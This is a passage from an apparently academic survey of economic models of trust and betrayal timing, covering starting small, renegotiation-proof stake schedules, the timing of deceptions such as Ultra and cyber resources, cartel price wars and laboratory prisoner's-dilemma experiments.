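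Ghosh and Ray model that uncertainty by adding habitual cheats, who care only about the current period. This gives a new pair its own reason to begin with a small test. Any positive stakes will expose a habitual cheat, so one round is enough. The pair can then jump to the highest stakes at which the threat of starting again still deters cheating. A patient opportunist would pass the same test and cheat after the stakes rose.

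Ghosh and Ray prove that the arrangement also needs enough habitual cheats, with the share of patient people below some threshold. When most strangers are patient, new pairs are willing to risk high stakes at once, so a betrayer loses little by starting again. In their simplest example, with the cheating gain used above, patient people must make up less than a third of those looking for a partner. Otherwise a patient person would do better to cheat one stranger after another. In Hua and Watson's game, by contrast, a larger share of good types makes trust easier to establish.

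Ghosh and Ray mention other deterrents to starting again with a new partner. Expensive gifts, such as engagement rings and lavish business dinners, can be a deterrent if they are worth less to the recipient than they cost the giver. Difficulty in finding a new partner can also be one, for example when an ethnic or family network refuses to deal with outsiders.

### Trial orders when the doubt is about ability

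A small start can also be worthwhile when nobody is tempted to cheat. In Rauch and Watson's model, the buyer doubts only a new supplier's ability. They quote an American firm's buyer: "I do not invest in plant X but in Mr. Y." The buyer in the model can start a large project at once, pay for a small trial, or look for another supplier. If the supplier fails at the large project, the buyer cannot recover the investment.

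Suppose a successful project is worth 10 and requires an investment of 5, while a new search is worth 1. A trial costs 0.3, takes one period and always reveals whether the supplier is capable, and the discount factor is again 0.9. If p is now the probability that the supplier is capable, the three choices are worth:

- 9.1p − 4.1 for starting the project at once
- 0.6 + 3.6p for the trial
- 0.9 for looking elsewhere

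The trial is best when p is between about 8% and 85%. Below that range the supplier is not worth testing, and above it the information is not worth the delay.

In the full model the buyer also decides how thorough the trial should be, for instance by sending engineers to the supplier's plant. A more thorough trial costs more but is more likely to be conclusive. Among suppliers worth testing, the buyer spends more on testing those with better prospects, because another inconclusive period would delay a more valuable project. Buyers are more likely to start small when the project is riskier and when other suppliers are expensive to find.

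An incapable supplier cannot choose when to fail, so the buyer can go straight from a successful trial to the full project. Rauch and Watson omit dishonesty from their basic model because buyers' routine monitoring leaves little room for it. When they add contract enforcement, they find that buyers who start small need to monitor suppliers less, because a supplier that shirks and loses its buyer must begin again with small orders from the next one.

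## Schedules that survive being renegotiated

A trusting side that has signed no contract may still keep to its schedule if it would lose enough by departing from it. In the equilibria from Hua and Watson described so far, the trusting side expects partners of every type to betray it at once if it ever sets stakes other than the planned ones. Even good types would betray, because they would expect no dealings afterwards.

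Two parties who can talk have little reason to let a relationship collapse over a change that would suit them both. Suppose the trusting side can propose a new plan at any time and its partner will believe it. A schedule then survives only if the trusting side still wants to follow it when each date arrives. Both simple schedules from the earlier illustrations fail this test, in opposite ways.

### Jumping ahead and stalling

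In the first schedule, the stakes climb slowly from 0.77 to 1 over 30 periods, and every bad type betrays in period 1. A partner who cooperates in period 1 is therefore certainly good. At the start of period 2, the rest of the schedule is worth about 8.9 to the trusting side, but moving to full stakes immediately would be worth 10.5. With no bad types left to screen out, the trusting side wants to skip the rest of the climb, and a good partner will readily agree.

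Bad types can work this out in advance. A partner with x = 30 gets 23.0 by betraying in period 1. If it expects full stakes in period 2, it gets 27.9 by cooperating once and then betraying. Even the least greedy bad type, with x = 11.5, gets 11.2 by waiting and only 8.8 by betraying at once. So they all wait, cooperation in period 1 doesn't distinguish good types from bad ones, and the trusting side no longer has a reason to jump to full stakes.

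In the second schedule, the stakes start at 0.15, and every bad type waits until the peak in period 30 to betray. Suppose the betrayal loss c is 1. When period 30 arrives, 62% of partners are about to betray, and going ahead is worth 3.4 to the trusting side. If the trusting side instead repeats the stakes of period 29 and delays the peak by one period, it earns 0.94 now and has the same prospect a period later, worth 4.0 in total. It would want to start stalling at about period 22.

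Bad types can foresee this too. The partner with x = 30 was indifferent between betraying in period 29 and in period 30. If it expects the stakes to stay the same in period 30, it betrays in period 29 or sooner, so the schedule no longer keeps everyone waiting until the stakes peak.

A schedule can therefore fail because too many bad types leave too early, which makes the trusting side want to raise the stakes faster, or because too many leave too late, which makes the trusting side want to stop. To survive, a schedule has to spread the departures out so that the trusting side never wants to do either.

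### When each side doubts the other

In *Starting Small and Renegotiation*, Watson looked for a schedule that survives renegotiation between two partners, each of whom may be good or bad. The partners agree on the path of the stakes together, but each decides alone whether and when to betray the other. Many paths are possible in equilibrium. Watson added two conditions, one to rule out small stalls and one to rule out small jumps, and proved that together they select a single path, on which the stakes start small and rise.

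Watson also found that the stakes rise faster, and the types separate faster, than when only one side is in doubt. A simple calculation suggests why. With one-sided doubt and very short periods, a bad type is willing to wait only if the stakes grow at a rate of at least r − 1/x. With two-sided doubt, a partner that waits also risks being the victim. If the other side betrays at a rate h per unit of time, the waiting partner loses the αx it was hoping to take and suffers a loss of αc as well. To keep it waiting, the stakes must now grow at

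r − 1/x + h(1 + c/x).

When r = 0.1, x = 12, c = 10 and h is zero, the stakes can grow by up to 1.7% per unit of time before an opportunist prefers to wait. A 1% chance of being betrayed in each unit of time raises this limit to 3.5%, because fear of betrayal makes the opportunist impatient.

Hua and Watson point to two weaknesses in this earlier work. No player chooses the path of the stakes, which comes from outside the game. Time is also continuous, so the small stalls and jumps are limiting cases and not part of the game itself. Their model, with one-sided doubt, separate periods and a range of bad types, fixes both problems. The trusting side chooses the stakes, and each revised plan it considers is an equilibrium from that date on.

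### What counts as a possible revision

A schedule is alteration-proof if the trusting side never gains by moving to a different point on it. At the start of any period, that side may propose new stakes for the period, and both sides then continue as if they had reached a different date in the original schedule. The change can be a stall, which repeats a date, or a jump, which skips one or more.

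The trusting side cannot skip to any date at any stakes, because its beliefs about its partner have to match the date it skips to. Suppose that partners with gains above 25 should leave in period 5, and those with gains between 20 and 25 in period 6. If the trusting side skips a step in period 5, it must act in period 6 as it would have acted in period 7 of the old plan, when only partners with gains below 20 would have remained. So the stakes it sets in period 5 have to make everyone above 20 leave and everyone below 20 stay, which the stakes planned for period 6 do. To stall, it repeats the previous period's stakes, and nobody leaves.

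Hua and Watson prove that if the trusting side never gains from a stall or a jump of one period, or from changing the stakes of a single period, it never gains from a longer jump either. Any schedule that passes has these properties:

- Good types never betray, and the stakes are at their maximum once the last bad type has left.
- Until then, the stakes grow at exactly the growth limit of the bad type on the margin, the greediest one that stays for the next period.

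The second property rules out the earlier illustration with slack, whose early stakes were lower than they needed to be. But both schedules above grow at the right rate for a marginal type and still fail, so the property is necessary but not sufficient.

The condition against stalling adds a floor to the trusting side's payoff. Let v be what the rest of the plan is worth to it at the start of a period, and α the stakes of the period before. By stalling once, it earns αΔ and has v again one period later. Stalling is unattractive only if

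v ≥ αΔ + δv, or v ≥ αΔ/(1 − δ).

The plan must always be worth at least as much as keeping the stakes at their most recent level forever, with everyone cooperating. The condition against jumping sets an upper limit on the plan's value, because if the future were worth much more than the present, the trusting side would skip ahead to it.

When periods have a fixed length, several schedules fit between the floor and the ceiling, whereas only one did in Watson's earlier result. As the periods shrink, the floor and the ceiling meet, and Hua and Watson prove that all the alteration-proof schedules converge on one path.

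A relationship with no trust at all also passes the test, since a trusting side that expects immediate betrayal has nothing to revise. Hua and Watson exclude it because both sides, whatever the partner's type, would prefer to switch to the path with trust. They also construct a version in which play returns to the original path within two periods after the trusting side departs from it, so the result does not depend on the expectation of collapse that sustained the earlier schedules.

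### The path that remains

Let x(t) be the betrayal gain of the type that is just leaving at time t. On the limiting path, the stakes grow at the rate

α′/α = r − 1/x(t),

where α′ is the rate of change of the stakes. This is the growth limit for very short periods, applied to a different partner at each moment. The greediest type, with gain b, leaves first, while the stakes are growing fastest. Growth then slows until the mildest bad type, with gain a, leaves just as the stakes reach their maximum.

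How quickly the types leave follows from the trusting side's payoff. Since floor and ceiling meet, the plan is worth exactly α/r at every moment. Suppose partners betray at a rate h. The trusting side receives α per unit of time, loses αc and the whole future value α/r at rate h, and gains α′/r per unit of time as the stakes grow. For the plan to go on being worth α/r, these must add up to a return of r on that value, which is α:

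α = α − h(αc + α/r) + α′/r.

Rearranging gives α′/α = (1 + rc)h. The stakes have to grow fast enough to compensate the trusting side for the betrayals it suffers along the way.

Hua and Watson write the same condition in terms of F(x), the share of all partners with gains no higher than x. On this path, F(x(t)) is the share of the original partners who are still in the relationship at time t. Their equation is

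α′/α = −(1 + rc) f(x)x′/F(x),

where f is the density of F. The fraction f(x)x′/F(x) is the growth rate of F, and it is negative because partners keep leaving. If q is the initial share of good types, all of whom stay, the posterior at time t is p = q/F(x(t)). It therefore grows at the rate at which F shrinks, so

α′/α = (1 + rc) p′/p.

Integrating both sides gives α = Kp^(1 + rc) for some constant K. At the peak the stakes are 1 and only good types are left, so p is 1 and K must be 1 as well. Hence

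α = p^(1 + rc).

At every moment, the stakes equal the trusting side's posterior confidence in its partner, raised to a power that depends on c, the harm from betrayal. With r = 0.1 and c = 1, the power is 1.1, so 50% confidence supports stakes of 0.47. The same confidence supports stakes of 0.25 when c = 10 and only 0.03 when c = 40. If betrayal does no harm, the stakes equal the confidence.

The formula also shows why the trusting side never wants to cut the process short. At a posterior of 50% with c = 1, continuing the plan is worth 0.467 × 10, or 4.67. Going to full stakes now would make all the remaining bad types betray at once, so the jump is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1, or 4.5. With c = 10, the plan is worth 2.5 and the jump is worth nothing. Continuing is also worth more at any other posterior p below 1. As a share of the full value 1/r, the jump is worth (1 + rc)p − rc, which is the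 tangent to the curve p^(1 + rc) at p = 1, and the curve lies above its tangent when c is positive. When c is zero, the two coincide and the trusting side is indifferent.

This gradual path may seem surprising given Ronald Coase's 1972 conjecture that a monopolist selling a durable good cannot keep its price high. Once the buyers willing to pay the most have bought, the seller will want to cut the price for the rest, so buyers who foresee this wait. If the seller can change its price very often, the price is low from the start. By analogy, we might expect a trusting side that can revise its plan very often to go to high stakes at once and accept the betrayals.

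Hua and Watson explain why it does not. First, a monopolist that cuts its price still makes money on every sale, including sales to buyers who would have paid more, whereas the trusting side loses when it is betrayed. Second, a monopolist earns nothing from buyers who are holding out, but the trusting side gains from partners who cooperate at low stakes.

### A worked example

Hua and Watson solve the case in which the bad types' gains are spread evenly between a and b. They set r = 0.1, c = 1 and a = 10.0105, so the mildest bad types are barely bad, since the dividing line for very short periods is 10. Write m for (a − bq)/(1 − q). The stakes then reach their maximum at time

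T = (1 + r)/(1 − rm) × [ (1/r) ln((rb − 1)/(ra − 1)) + m ln q ].

Take q = 0.3337 and b = 30. Then bq is 10.011, almost equal to a, so m and the second term in the square brackets are close to zero. The first term is 75.5 and the factor in front is 1.1, so T is 83.1.

These numbers also make the whole path simple. The type leaving at time t is approximately

x(t) = 10 + 20e^(−t/11),

and the posterior is close to 10/x(t). The table follows the relationship to its peak.

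| Time | Type just leaving | Probability partner is good | Stakes | Growth rate of stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 33% | 0.30 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 18.1 | 55% | 0.52 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 13.2 | 76% | 0.73 | 2.5% |
| 40 | 10.5 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.5% |
| 60 | 10.1 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.1% |
| 83.1 | 10.01 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.01% |

The trusting side now learns something from every stretch of cooperation, whereas in the earlier schedule with 4% growth it learned nothing from 39 of the 40 kept promises. But it learns more and more slowly. The last 5% of the stakes takes half of the total time, because the last bad types are so close to good that almost any growth would make them wait to defect. If a were exactly 10, that last stretch would never end.

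The next table compares three populations. The second row differs from the first only in the share of good types, and the third differs from the first only in the greediest type.

| Good types | Greediest type (b) | Opening stakes | Time to reach 0.9 | Time to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 30 | 0.30 | 33 | 83 |
| 20% | 30 | 0.17 | 64 | 149 |
| 33% | 60 | 0.30 | 20 | 44 |

When good types are rarer, the stakes start lower and take much longer to reach their full level. The trusting side begins with less confidence, and more bad partners have to leave before it can offer full stakes.

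A greedier pool of bad types, meaning a higher b, shortens the time to the peak but doesn't change the opening stakes, which are q^(1 + rc). In their discussion, Hua and Watson write that raising b has the same implications as lowering the share of good types, namely a smaller start and a slower rise. Their formula, formal proposition and plotted curves all contradict this, and the formula is right.

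First, greedier partners are less willing to wait, so the stakes can grow faster while they are leaving. The opening rate is 8.3% with b = 60, against 6.7% with b = 30. Second, the same number of bad partners is now spread over a wider range of gains, so fewer of them are close to the dividing line, where partners slow the process.

The trusting side's expected payoff at the start is the opening stakes divided by r, or 2.99 in both the first and the third rows. How much its partners would gain by betraying it doesn't affect this payoff, because its own loss per unit of stakes is the same in every case. Greedier partners call for more caution only if they also do more harm. If c were 10 instead of 1 in the first row, the opening stakes would fall to 0.11 and the climb would take 151 time units.

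The correction matters for Hua and Watson's application to venture capital. They expect investors to start with less money and wait longer before taking a firm public in industries where outsiders find it hard to judge an entrepreneur. They consider empirical work on staged financing by Paul Gompers and Xuan Tian consistent with this prediction. The formula supports it if such industries have fewer good entrepreneurs. If the only difference is that a bad entrepreneur can take more, the formula predicts the same first investment and a shorter wait.

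### Who may revise the plan

This test assumes that the trusting side can revise the schedule without the partner's consent. Hua and Watson point out that requiring consent would weaken the test, so more schedules would survive. Every type of partner welcomes any jump the trusting side wants, but the trusting side also wants some stalls that no type of partner wants, and the partner would veto those.

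They find that if the partner dictated revisions instead, the stakes would start higher and then rise at a pace that leaves the trusting side with an expected payoff of zero until all the bad types have betrayed.

The difference can be very large. The table compares three arrangements for the earlier example, in which one partner in five is good, the bad types all have gains very close to 12, the betrayal loss is 10, r = 0.1 and periods are very short. In the first, the trusting side commits to the best schedule on which all bad types wait until the peak to betray.

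| Who can revise the plan | Opening stakes | Time to full stakes | Worth to the trusting side | Worth to a good partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.64 | 26 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| The trusting side | 0.04 | 193 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The partner | 0.86 | 9 | 0 | 9.5 |

When the plan can be revised, the trusting side loses more than nine tenths of what it could have had, and a good partner loses about as much. The schedule in the first row ends with a step worth −6 to the trusting side, which would refuse to take it if it could. Bad types cooperate for 26 time units because they know the step will come. Without that assurance, the stakes can rise only in line with the trusting side's confidence. Here the stakes cannot grow faster than 1.7% per unit of time without making every bad type wait, so confidence grows at 0.8%.

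The loss is smaller when the bad types are more varied. In the population used for the two illustrations, with 38% good types, gains between 11.5 and 30 and a betrayal loss of 5, the trusting side gets 4.7 from a binding schedule and 2.4 from one that can be revised. The greedy types in this population leave early, while the stakes are still growing fast.

Renegotiation does no such damage in Ghosh and Ray's model, where people can always find new partners. Each new pair may rewrite its own plan, taking everyone else's customs as given. As long as there are enough habitual cheats for cooperation to be possible, this freedom does not lower the best payoff that a social norm can deliver. A single small test removes those cheats, so nobody has to promise a later step to keep them waiting.

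## When events set the stakes

A trusting side can follow a schedule only if it controls the stakes, and often it does not. The money that passes through a bookkeeper's hands grows with the firm's sales, a spy's access becomes more valuable when war breaks out, and an AI developer gives up more by keeping its safety promises as its models become more capable. The trusting side can still end the relationship, but it cannot choose how fast the temptation grows.

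Outside events can easily push the growth of the stakes above every bad type's growth limit. That limit is below 1/δ however greedy the partner is, so with a discount factor of 0.95, all bad types wait to defect if the stakes grow 5.3% a period. Good and bad partners then behave identically, so the posterior stays equal to the prior.

Suppose the stakes grow by 20% after the bookkeeper's first year, 19% after the second, and so on down to zero, with Δ = 1. No dishonest bookkeeper steals in the first fifteen years. One with x = 100 steals in year 17, when the stakes are 6.5 times their starting level and the next increase is only 4%. One with x = 30 waits until year 20. The owner therefore learns nothing from the first fifteen clean audits but a good deal from the next few.

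A pause in growth may not expose anyone either. A partner with x = 30 waits through a pause of up to 17 periods if it knows the stakes will then rise once, by 50%. It also waits when the rise is uncertain, as long as there is a constant chance of at least about 3.5% each period that the stakes will jump by 50% in the next one.

### When the opportunity may disappear

Waiting is riskier if the partner could lose its chance to betray. The firm may be sold, or a new manager may replace the bookkeeper for unrelated reasons. Let h be the probability that this happens before the next period, and assume for now that the partner gets nothing afterwards. Cooperating once and then betraying is better than betraying now when

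αΔ + δ(1 − h)α′x > αx,

which rearranges to

α′/α > (x − Δ)/(δ(1 − h)x).

This is the earlier growth limit divided by 1 − h. With δ = 0.95, Δ = 1 and x = 30, the limit without risk is 1.018. If the stakes grow by 50% a period, waiting is the better choice as long as 1.5 is more than 1.018/(1 − h), which is true until h reaches about 32%. When growth and h are constant, the comparison has the same result every period, so a partner that waits once keeps waiting until growth slows.

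The table gives the highest h at which three bad types still prefer to wait.

| Growth per period | x = 25 | x = 30 | x = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.1% | 7.5% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 32.6% | 32.2% | 30.5% |
| 100% | 49.5% | 49.1% | 47.9% |

Greed matters less as growth gets faster. At 10% growth, a risk of 6% would make the greediest of the three betray at once while the other two waited. At 50% growth, all three would make the same decision at almost any level of risk.

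Waiting can be the right choice even for a partner that will probably never get to betray. If the stakes start at 0.1 and grow by 50% a period until they reach 1, and h is 20%, a partner with x = 30 gets 3 by betraying at once. Its expected payoff from waiting for full stakes is about 6.6, although the relationship has only a 26% chance of lasting the six periods this takes. Across many such relationships, about three quarters would end without a betrayal, even if every partner were a bad type, and the rest would end in betrayal at full stakes.

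The 32% figure holds only if the partner loses everything when it loses its chance to betray. If the only risk is that the stakes will stop growing, the partner can still betray at their current level, and waiting is still better than betraying now until the probability that growth stops reaches about 96% per period. Uncertainty about when the stakes will peak is therefore a much weaker reason to betray early than the prospect of dismissal.

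The prospect of dismissal also affects good types, because it makes cooperation less valuable. At constant stakes, a 20% risk each period that the relationship will end lowers the dividing line between good and bad types from 20 to about 4.2. A partner with x = 10, who would otherwise have cooperated forever, now betrays once the stakes stop growing.

### Saving a deception for an important occasion

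Stakes may also rise and fall unpredictably. Axelrod's paper covers this case for a government deciding when to use up a means of deception, such as a double agent or a broken code. The government knows the current stakes but not when a more important occasion will arise, and its decision to use the resource or hold it back does not affect the stakes.

Wartime Britain faced this problem with Ultra, its intelligence from German ciphers. If Britain acted on too much of the intelligence, it could lose the source. Some writers believe Britain deliberately left Coventry exposed to a German air raid to protect the secret, though Axelrod notes that other historians dispute this.

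Axelrod illustrates the choice with a die. The player pays to stay in the game and can stop after any roll to collect that roll's value. Accepting the first roll brings $7 on average. Holding out for at least a three brings $8.25, the highest average available, and insisting on a six loses $3. These values fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and pays $3 per spot. The best policy in Axelrod's model is always to use the resource when the stakes reach some threshold and otherwise keep it.

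Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the model to secret ways into an opponent's computers. They describe each such resource by two probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner does not use it, and stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work if the owner does. Let q be the probability that a year's stakes reach the threshold, and G the average gain in the years when they do. The value of the resource is then

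V = q(G + δSV) + (1 − q)δPV.

A betrayal that ends the relationship corresponds to S = 0. The owner should then use the resource when today's stakes exceed δPV, the present value of keeping it. The next table applies this rule with δ = 0.9 and six equally likely levels of stakes. The levels are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in the middle column and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 in the last column, which makes the rare occasions there much more important than the typical ones.

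| Chance of surviving a year unused | Use it when stakes of 1 to 6 reach | Use it when stakes of 1 to 32 reach |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 4 |
| 60% | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 4 | 16 |
| 100% | 5 | 32 |

With the second set of stakes, an owner who is sure of keeping the resource uses it only on the most important occasion, and waits six years for it on average. If the resource has only a 30% chance of surviving each year, the owner uses it on any occasion worth 4 or more, which comes up in four years out of six.

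Low persistence does the most to shorten the wait. Impatience has the same effect, since δ and P enter the rule only as a product. High stealth also brings the first use forward, because the owner can expect to use the resource again. In Axelrod and Iliev's calculations with stakes of 1 to 6 and a persistence of 80%, the best threshold falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 10% to 80%. If the stakes are constant, there is no reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev's example is that criminals with stolen credit card details should use them as soon and for as long as they can. A fraudster with an invented borrower and a rising credit limit gains by waiting.

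The frequency of important events matters too. In a footnote, Axelrod credits William R. Harris with the point that the risk of losing a resource may be constant per year rather than per event. If a double agent has an 80% chance of surviving each year, the chance of surviving until the next important event is about 98% in a war with one such event a month, but 33% in a peace with one every five years. A government that expects a long peace may therefore do better to use the agent for something smaller, such as misleading the other side about which weapons to buy.

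Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to several real decisions. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four previously unknown software flaws. Its makers could lose it if someone fixed any of them, so its persistence was probably low, and its makers used it early. Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too soon in 2010, when it stopped exporting rare-earth materials after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. China supplied 97% of the world's rare-earth exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in other sources, so China could not use the same threat again.

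These cases show how to apply the model but do little to test it. Axelrod and Iliev estimated the stakes, stealth and persistence after they knew what had happened. A different estimate of how much the captain mattered to China would have made the same decision look well timed. Their advice depends less on such estimates. They warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be saving its best resources for something more important.

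When the parties have some control over the stakes, Axelrod suggests keeping them even. A treaty on withdrawing troops can divide the withdrawal into similar stages so that no stage offers an unusually good moment to break it. Even stages remove the reason to wait for a better moment to break the treaty. But each stage must also be small compared with the value of those that follow, as in Schelling's argument, or a party would break the treaty at the first stage.

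### Temptation without bad types

Cooperation can be hardest to sustain when the stakes peak, even in a group without bad types. The firms in a cartel may all know they are alike, yet each can gain by undercutting the others. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) studies cartels whose members cannot sign enforceable contracts and rely on the threat of a price war.

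In their model, demand varies at random from period to period, and the firms observe it before they set their prices. If all of them charge the monopoly price, they share the monopoly profit equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the others captures the whole market for one period, after which competition removes everyone's profits for good. With N firms, the cheat gains N − 1 times its usual share, and this gain is larger when demand is high. It loses its future profit from the cartel, which does not depend on today's demand because each period's demand is independent of the last. A large enough boom therefore makes cheating worthwhile.

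For example, suppose two firms each earn 1 in a slack period and 4 in a boom when both charge the monopoly price. Slack periods and booms are equally likely, and the discount factor is 0.6. Future profits are then worth 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times the average profit per period. If the firms always charged the monopoly price, the average would be 2.5, and a firm that cheated would lose 3.75 in future profits. That loss would deter cheating in a slack period, when cheating gains 1, but not in a boom, when it gains 4.

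The firms can save the cartel by together lowering their price in booms until each earns only 3. The average profit then falls to 2 and the loss from a price war to 3, which equals what a cheat would now gain in a boom, so no firm cheats. An outsider who saw the lower prices might mistake them for a sign that the cartel had broken down.

The firms need an intermediate price to do this. An earlier version of the paper, Rotemberg and Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), also considers firms that can choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive price. These firms generally compete in booms and cooperate less often overall. In the example, the cartel fails in slack periods as well. If the firms earn nothing in booms, the average profit is only 0.5, so a firm that cheats in a slack period can gain 1 and loses only 0.75.

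Rotemberg and Saloner point to price wars that happened when demand was high, among American railways in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, although many economists had believed that price wars mostly happen in recessions. They also looked at cement, an industry with a reputation for cartels that collapse in recessions, and were surprised to find that its prices tended to fall when the economy was strong. This evidence fits their theory, but prices can also fall in a boom for other reasons, such as new firms entering the market.

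### When cooperation is expected to shrink

If demand is independent from one period to the next, a boom today doesn't help firms predict demand tomorrow, but in real business cycles growth and decline both tend to last. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, let firms' expectations about demand change over the cycle. In their model, the gain from cheating is still greatest in booms, but firms find it hardest to collude in recessions, because a price war then costs them little in future profits. At the same level of demand, prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

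The trust game shows why the direction matters. If the stakes change by a constant factor g each period, the value of cooperating for ever, per unit of today's stakes, is

Δ(1 + δg + δ²g² + …) = Δ/(1 − δg),

as long as δg is below 1. The partner keeps faith if x is no higher than this. With δ = 0.9 and Δ = 1, the largest betrayal gain compatible with cooperation is about

- 18 if the stakes are expected to keep growing by 5% a period
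- 10 if they are expected to stay level
- 7 if they are expected to keep falling by 5% a period.

A partner with x = 8 will betray when a lasting 5% decline begins, even though it is a good type. A partner with x = 15 is a bad type but has no reason to betray while it expects growth to continue. Neither partner's gain per unit of stakes has changed, and neither has become less patient. The trusting side could correctly judge the first partner to be good and still be betrayed at the peak.

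If everyone can foresee a permanent decline, trust unravels backwards from the point where the decline begins, as it does from the last of Schelling's gifts. A partner known to have x = 8 would betray once the decline began, so the trusting side would offer nothing from then on. Nothing would then deter the partner from betraying in the period before. In a business cycle, cooperation can survive because both sides expect demand to recover.

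How long a change lasts also matters. If the stakes fall by 5% once and then stay level, the largest compatible gain falls only from 10 to 9.6. A one-period surge to twice the usual stakes lowers it to 5.5, because the partner can collect double by betraying now but would earn only the usual amount from later cooperation. If the surge interrupts a lasting 5% decline, it falls to about 3.9.

The two theories are therefore compatible. *Collusion over the Business Cycle* (1997) combines them by treating Rotemberg and Saloner's booms as temporary shocks within longer phases of growth and recession. On that view, partners are most tempted to defect when the stakes are temporarily high and they expect worse times ahead.

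Later work found exceptions to Haltiwanger and Harrington's result. Firms with little spare capacity cannot increase output much during a price war, so they still earn decent profits during one if demand is strong. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* shows that if capacities are small enough, growing demand can reduce the loss from cheating, even though it raises the profits from collusion. Knittel and Lepore (2006), in *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, let firms choose their capacity. They find that if capacity is expensive enough, prices at a given level of demand are generally lower in booms than in recessions, the reverse of Haltiwanger and Harrington's finding.

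The trust game similarly assumes that a partner that betrays gets nothing afterwards. If it could still collect 80% of its later income from cooperation while the stakes were growing by 5%, the largest gain from betrayal compatible with cooperation would be 4.4 instead of 18. That is below the limit of 7 for a partner that faces a 5% decline and would lose everything by betraying. Expected growth keeps a partner faithful only if betrayal would prevent it from benefiting from that growth. An employee who can take the firm's best clients to a competitor has less to lose from betraying a growing firm.

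### Constant stakes and repeated betrayals

In *Trust and Betrayals*, Harry Pei keeps the stakes constant and lets the relationship continue after a betrayal, so the timing of betrayals depends on reputation alone. A long-lived seller meets a new buyer in every period. The buyer knows how the seller treated all earlier buyers and decides whether to buy. If the buyer doesn't buy, both get nothing. If the buyer buys and the service is poor, the seller earns 1 and the buyer loses c. If the service is good, the seller earns 1 − θ and the buyer gains b.

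The seller's cost of good service, θ, is hidden from buyers but always above zero, so every type of seller is tempted to give bad service on every sale. A buyer is willing to buy if the chance of good service is at least c/(b + c). Pei looks for the equilibria in which a patient seller does best and constructs one that comes close to the highest payoff each type can get.

That equilibrium begins with a learning phase, and all the betrayals happen during it. In this phase, high-cost sellers always betray when their reputation is near its maximum. Even the lowest-cost seller sometimes provides poor service, though less often than the others.

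The learning phase ends when either buyers become certain that the seller has the lowest cost or the seller uses up what amounts to an allowance of betrayals. When the allowance has almost run out, a lowest-cost seller always provides good service, so one more betrayal proves that the seller's cost is higher. After the learning phase, buyers still stay away in some periods, but every type of seller serves them well whenever they buy, so good service is no longer evidence of a low cost.

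Suppose b equals c, so that buyers need at least an even chance of good service, and θ is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. In equilibria close to the best for a very patient seller, the middle type provides good service in about 44% of periods, provides poor service in another 44%, and has no customer in the remaining 11%. These shares are discounted, so earlier periods count more. This type's average payoff is about 0.71 per period, compared with at most 0.6 if buyers knew its cost.

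The learning phase has to be long for this to work. After it ends, a seller can average no more than 1 − θ, so the extra profit from hiding a higher cost must come before then. As the seller becomes more patient, the phase's expected length grows without limit, and buyers learn very slowly. Other equilibria exist, including one in which no buyer ever buys. Pei's results describe the pattern of betrayals that serves a patient seller best.

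## What laboratory experiments show

Laboratory experimenters can set the stakes, keep partners anonymous and record every betrayal. They have tested whether people cooperate early because larger stakes lie ahead, and whether starting small leaves partners better off.

### Moving the stakes to a second play

In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma twice. In each play, a player could either pull x points towards themselves (defect) or push 3x points to their partner (cooperate). A player always earned x more by pulling, whatever their partner did, but both got 3x if both pushed and only x if both pulled.

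The two values of x added up to 10, so the experimenters could shift stakes between the plays without changing the total. They ran five sessions, each with 22 students and 20 rounds, for a total of 1,100 games. In every round, each student met a new partner and the computer drew a new split of the stakes.

A selfish player has no reason to cooperate in the second play, because nothing follows it. Cooperating in the first play costs the player x₁, and the partner's cooperation in the second is worth 3x₂ to the player. The player therefore gains by cooperating in the first play only if this raises the probability that the partner cooperates in the second by more than x₁/(3x₂). That is about 33 percentage points if the stakes are equal, but only about 4 if nine tenths of them are in the second play. If less than a quarter are there, no increase is large enough.

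| Share of stakes in second play | Cooperated in first play | Cooperated in second play | First-play cooperators who then defected | Average joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | – | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | – | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | at least 67% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | at least 71% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | at least 81% | 31.6 |
| 80% | 76% | 14% | at least 82% | 30.6 |
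| 90% | 78% | 8% | at least 90% | 26.0 |

The fourth column is calculated from the second and third. In the last row, 78% cooperated in the first play and 8% in the second, so at least 70 of every 78 first-play cooperators must have defected in the second play.

First-play cooperation rose steeply once the second play held a large part of the stakes. Some of this rise came from people being kinder when little was at stake in the first play. When a play was worth a tenth of the total, 38% cooperated if it was the second play, with no later play to protect, and 78% cooperated if it was the first. The difference of 40 percentage points is a rough measure of how many people cooperated for the sake of the larger play to come.

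Across all the splits with something at stake in both plays, 232 pairs cooperated in the first play, but only 26 of them did so again in the second. In 127 pairs both players defected, and in the other 79 one of them did. When the first play was worth nothing and the second carried all the stakes, 10.5% of players cooperated in the second. When the first play carried a tenth of the stakes, 8% did, so a small trial before a ninefold rise did not make players more cooperative in the large play.

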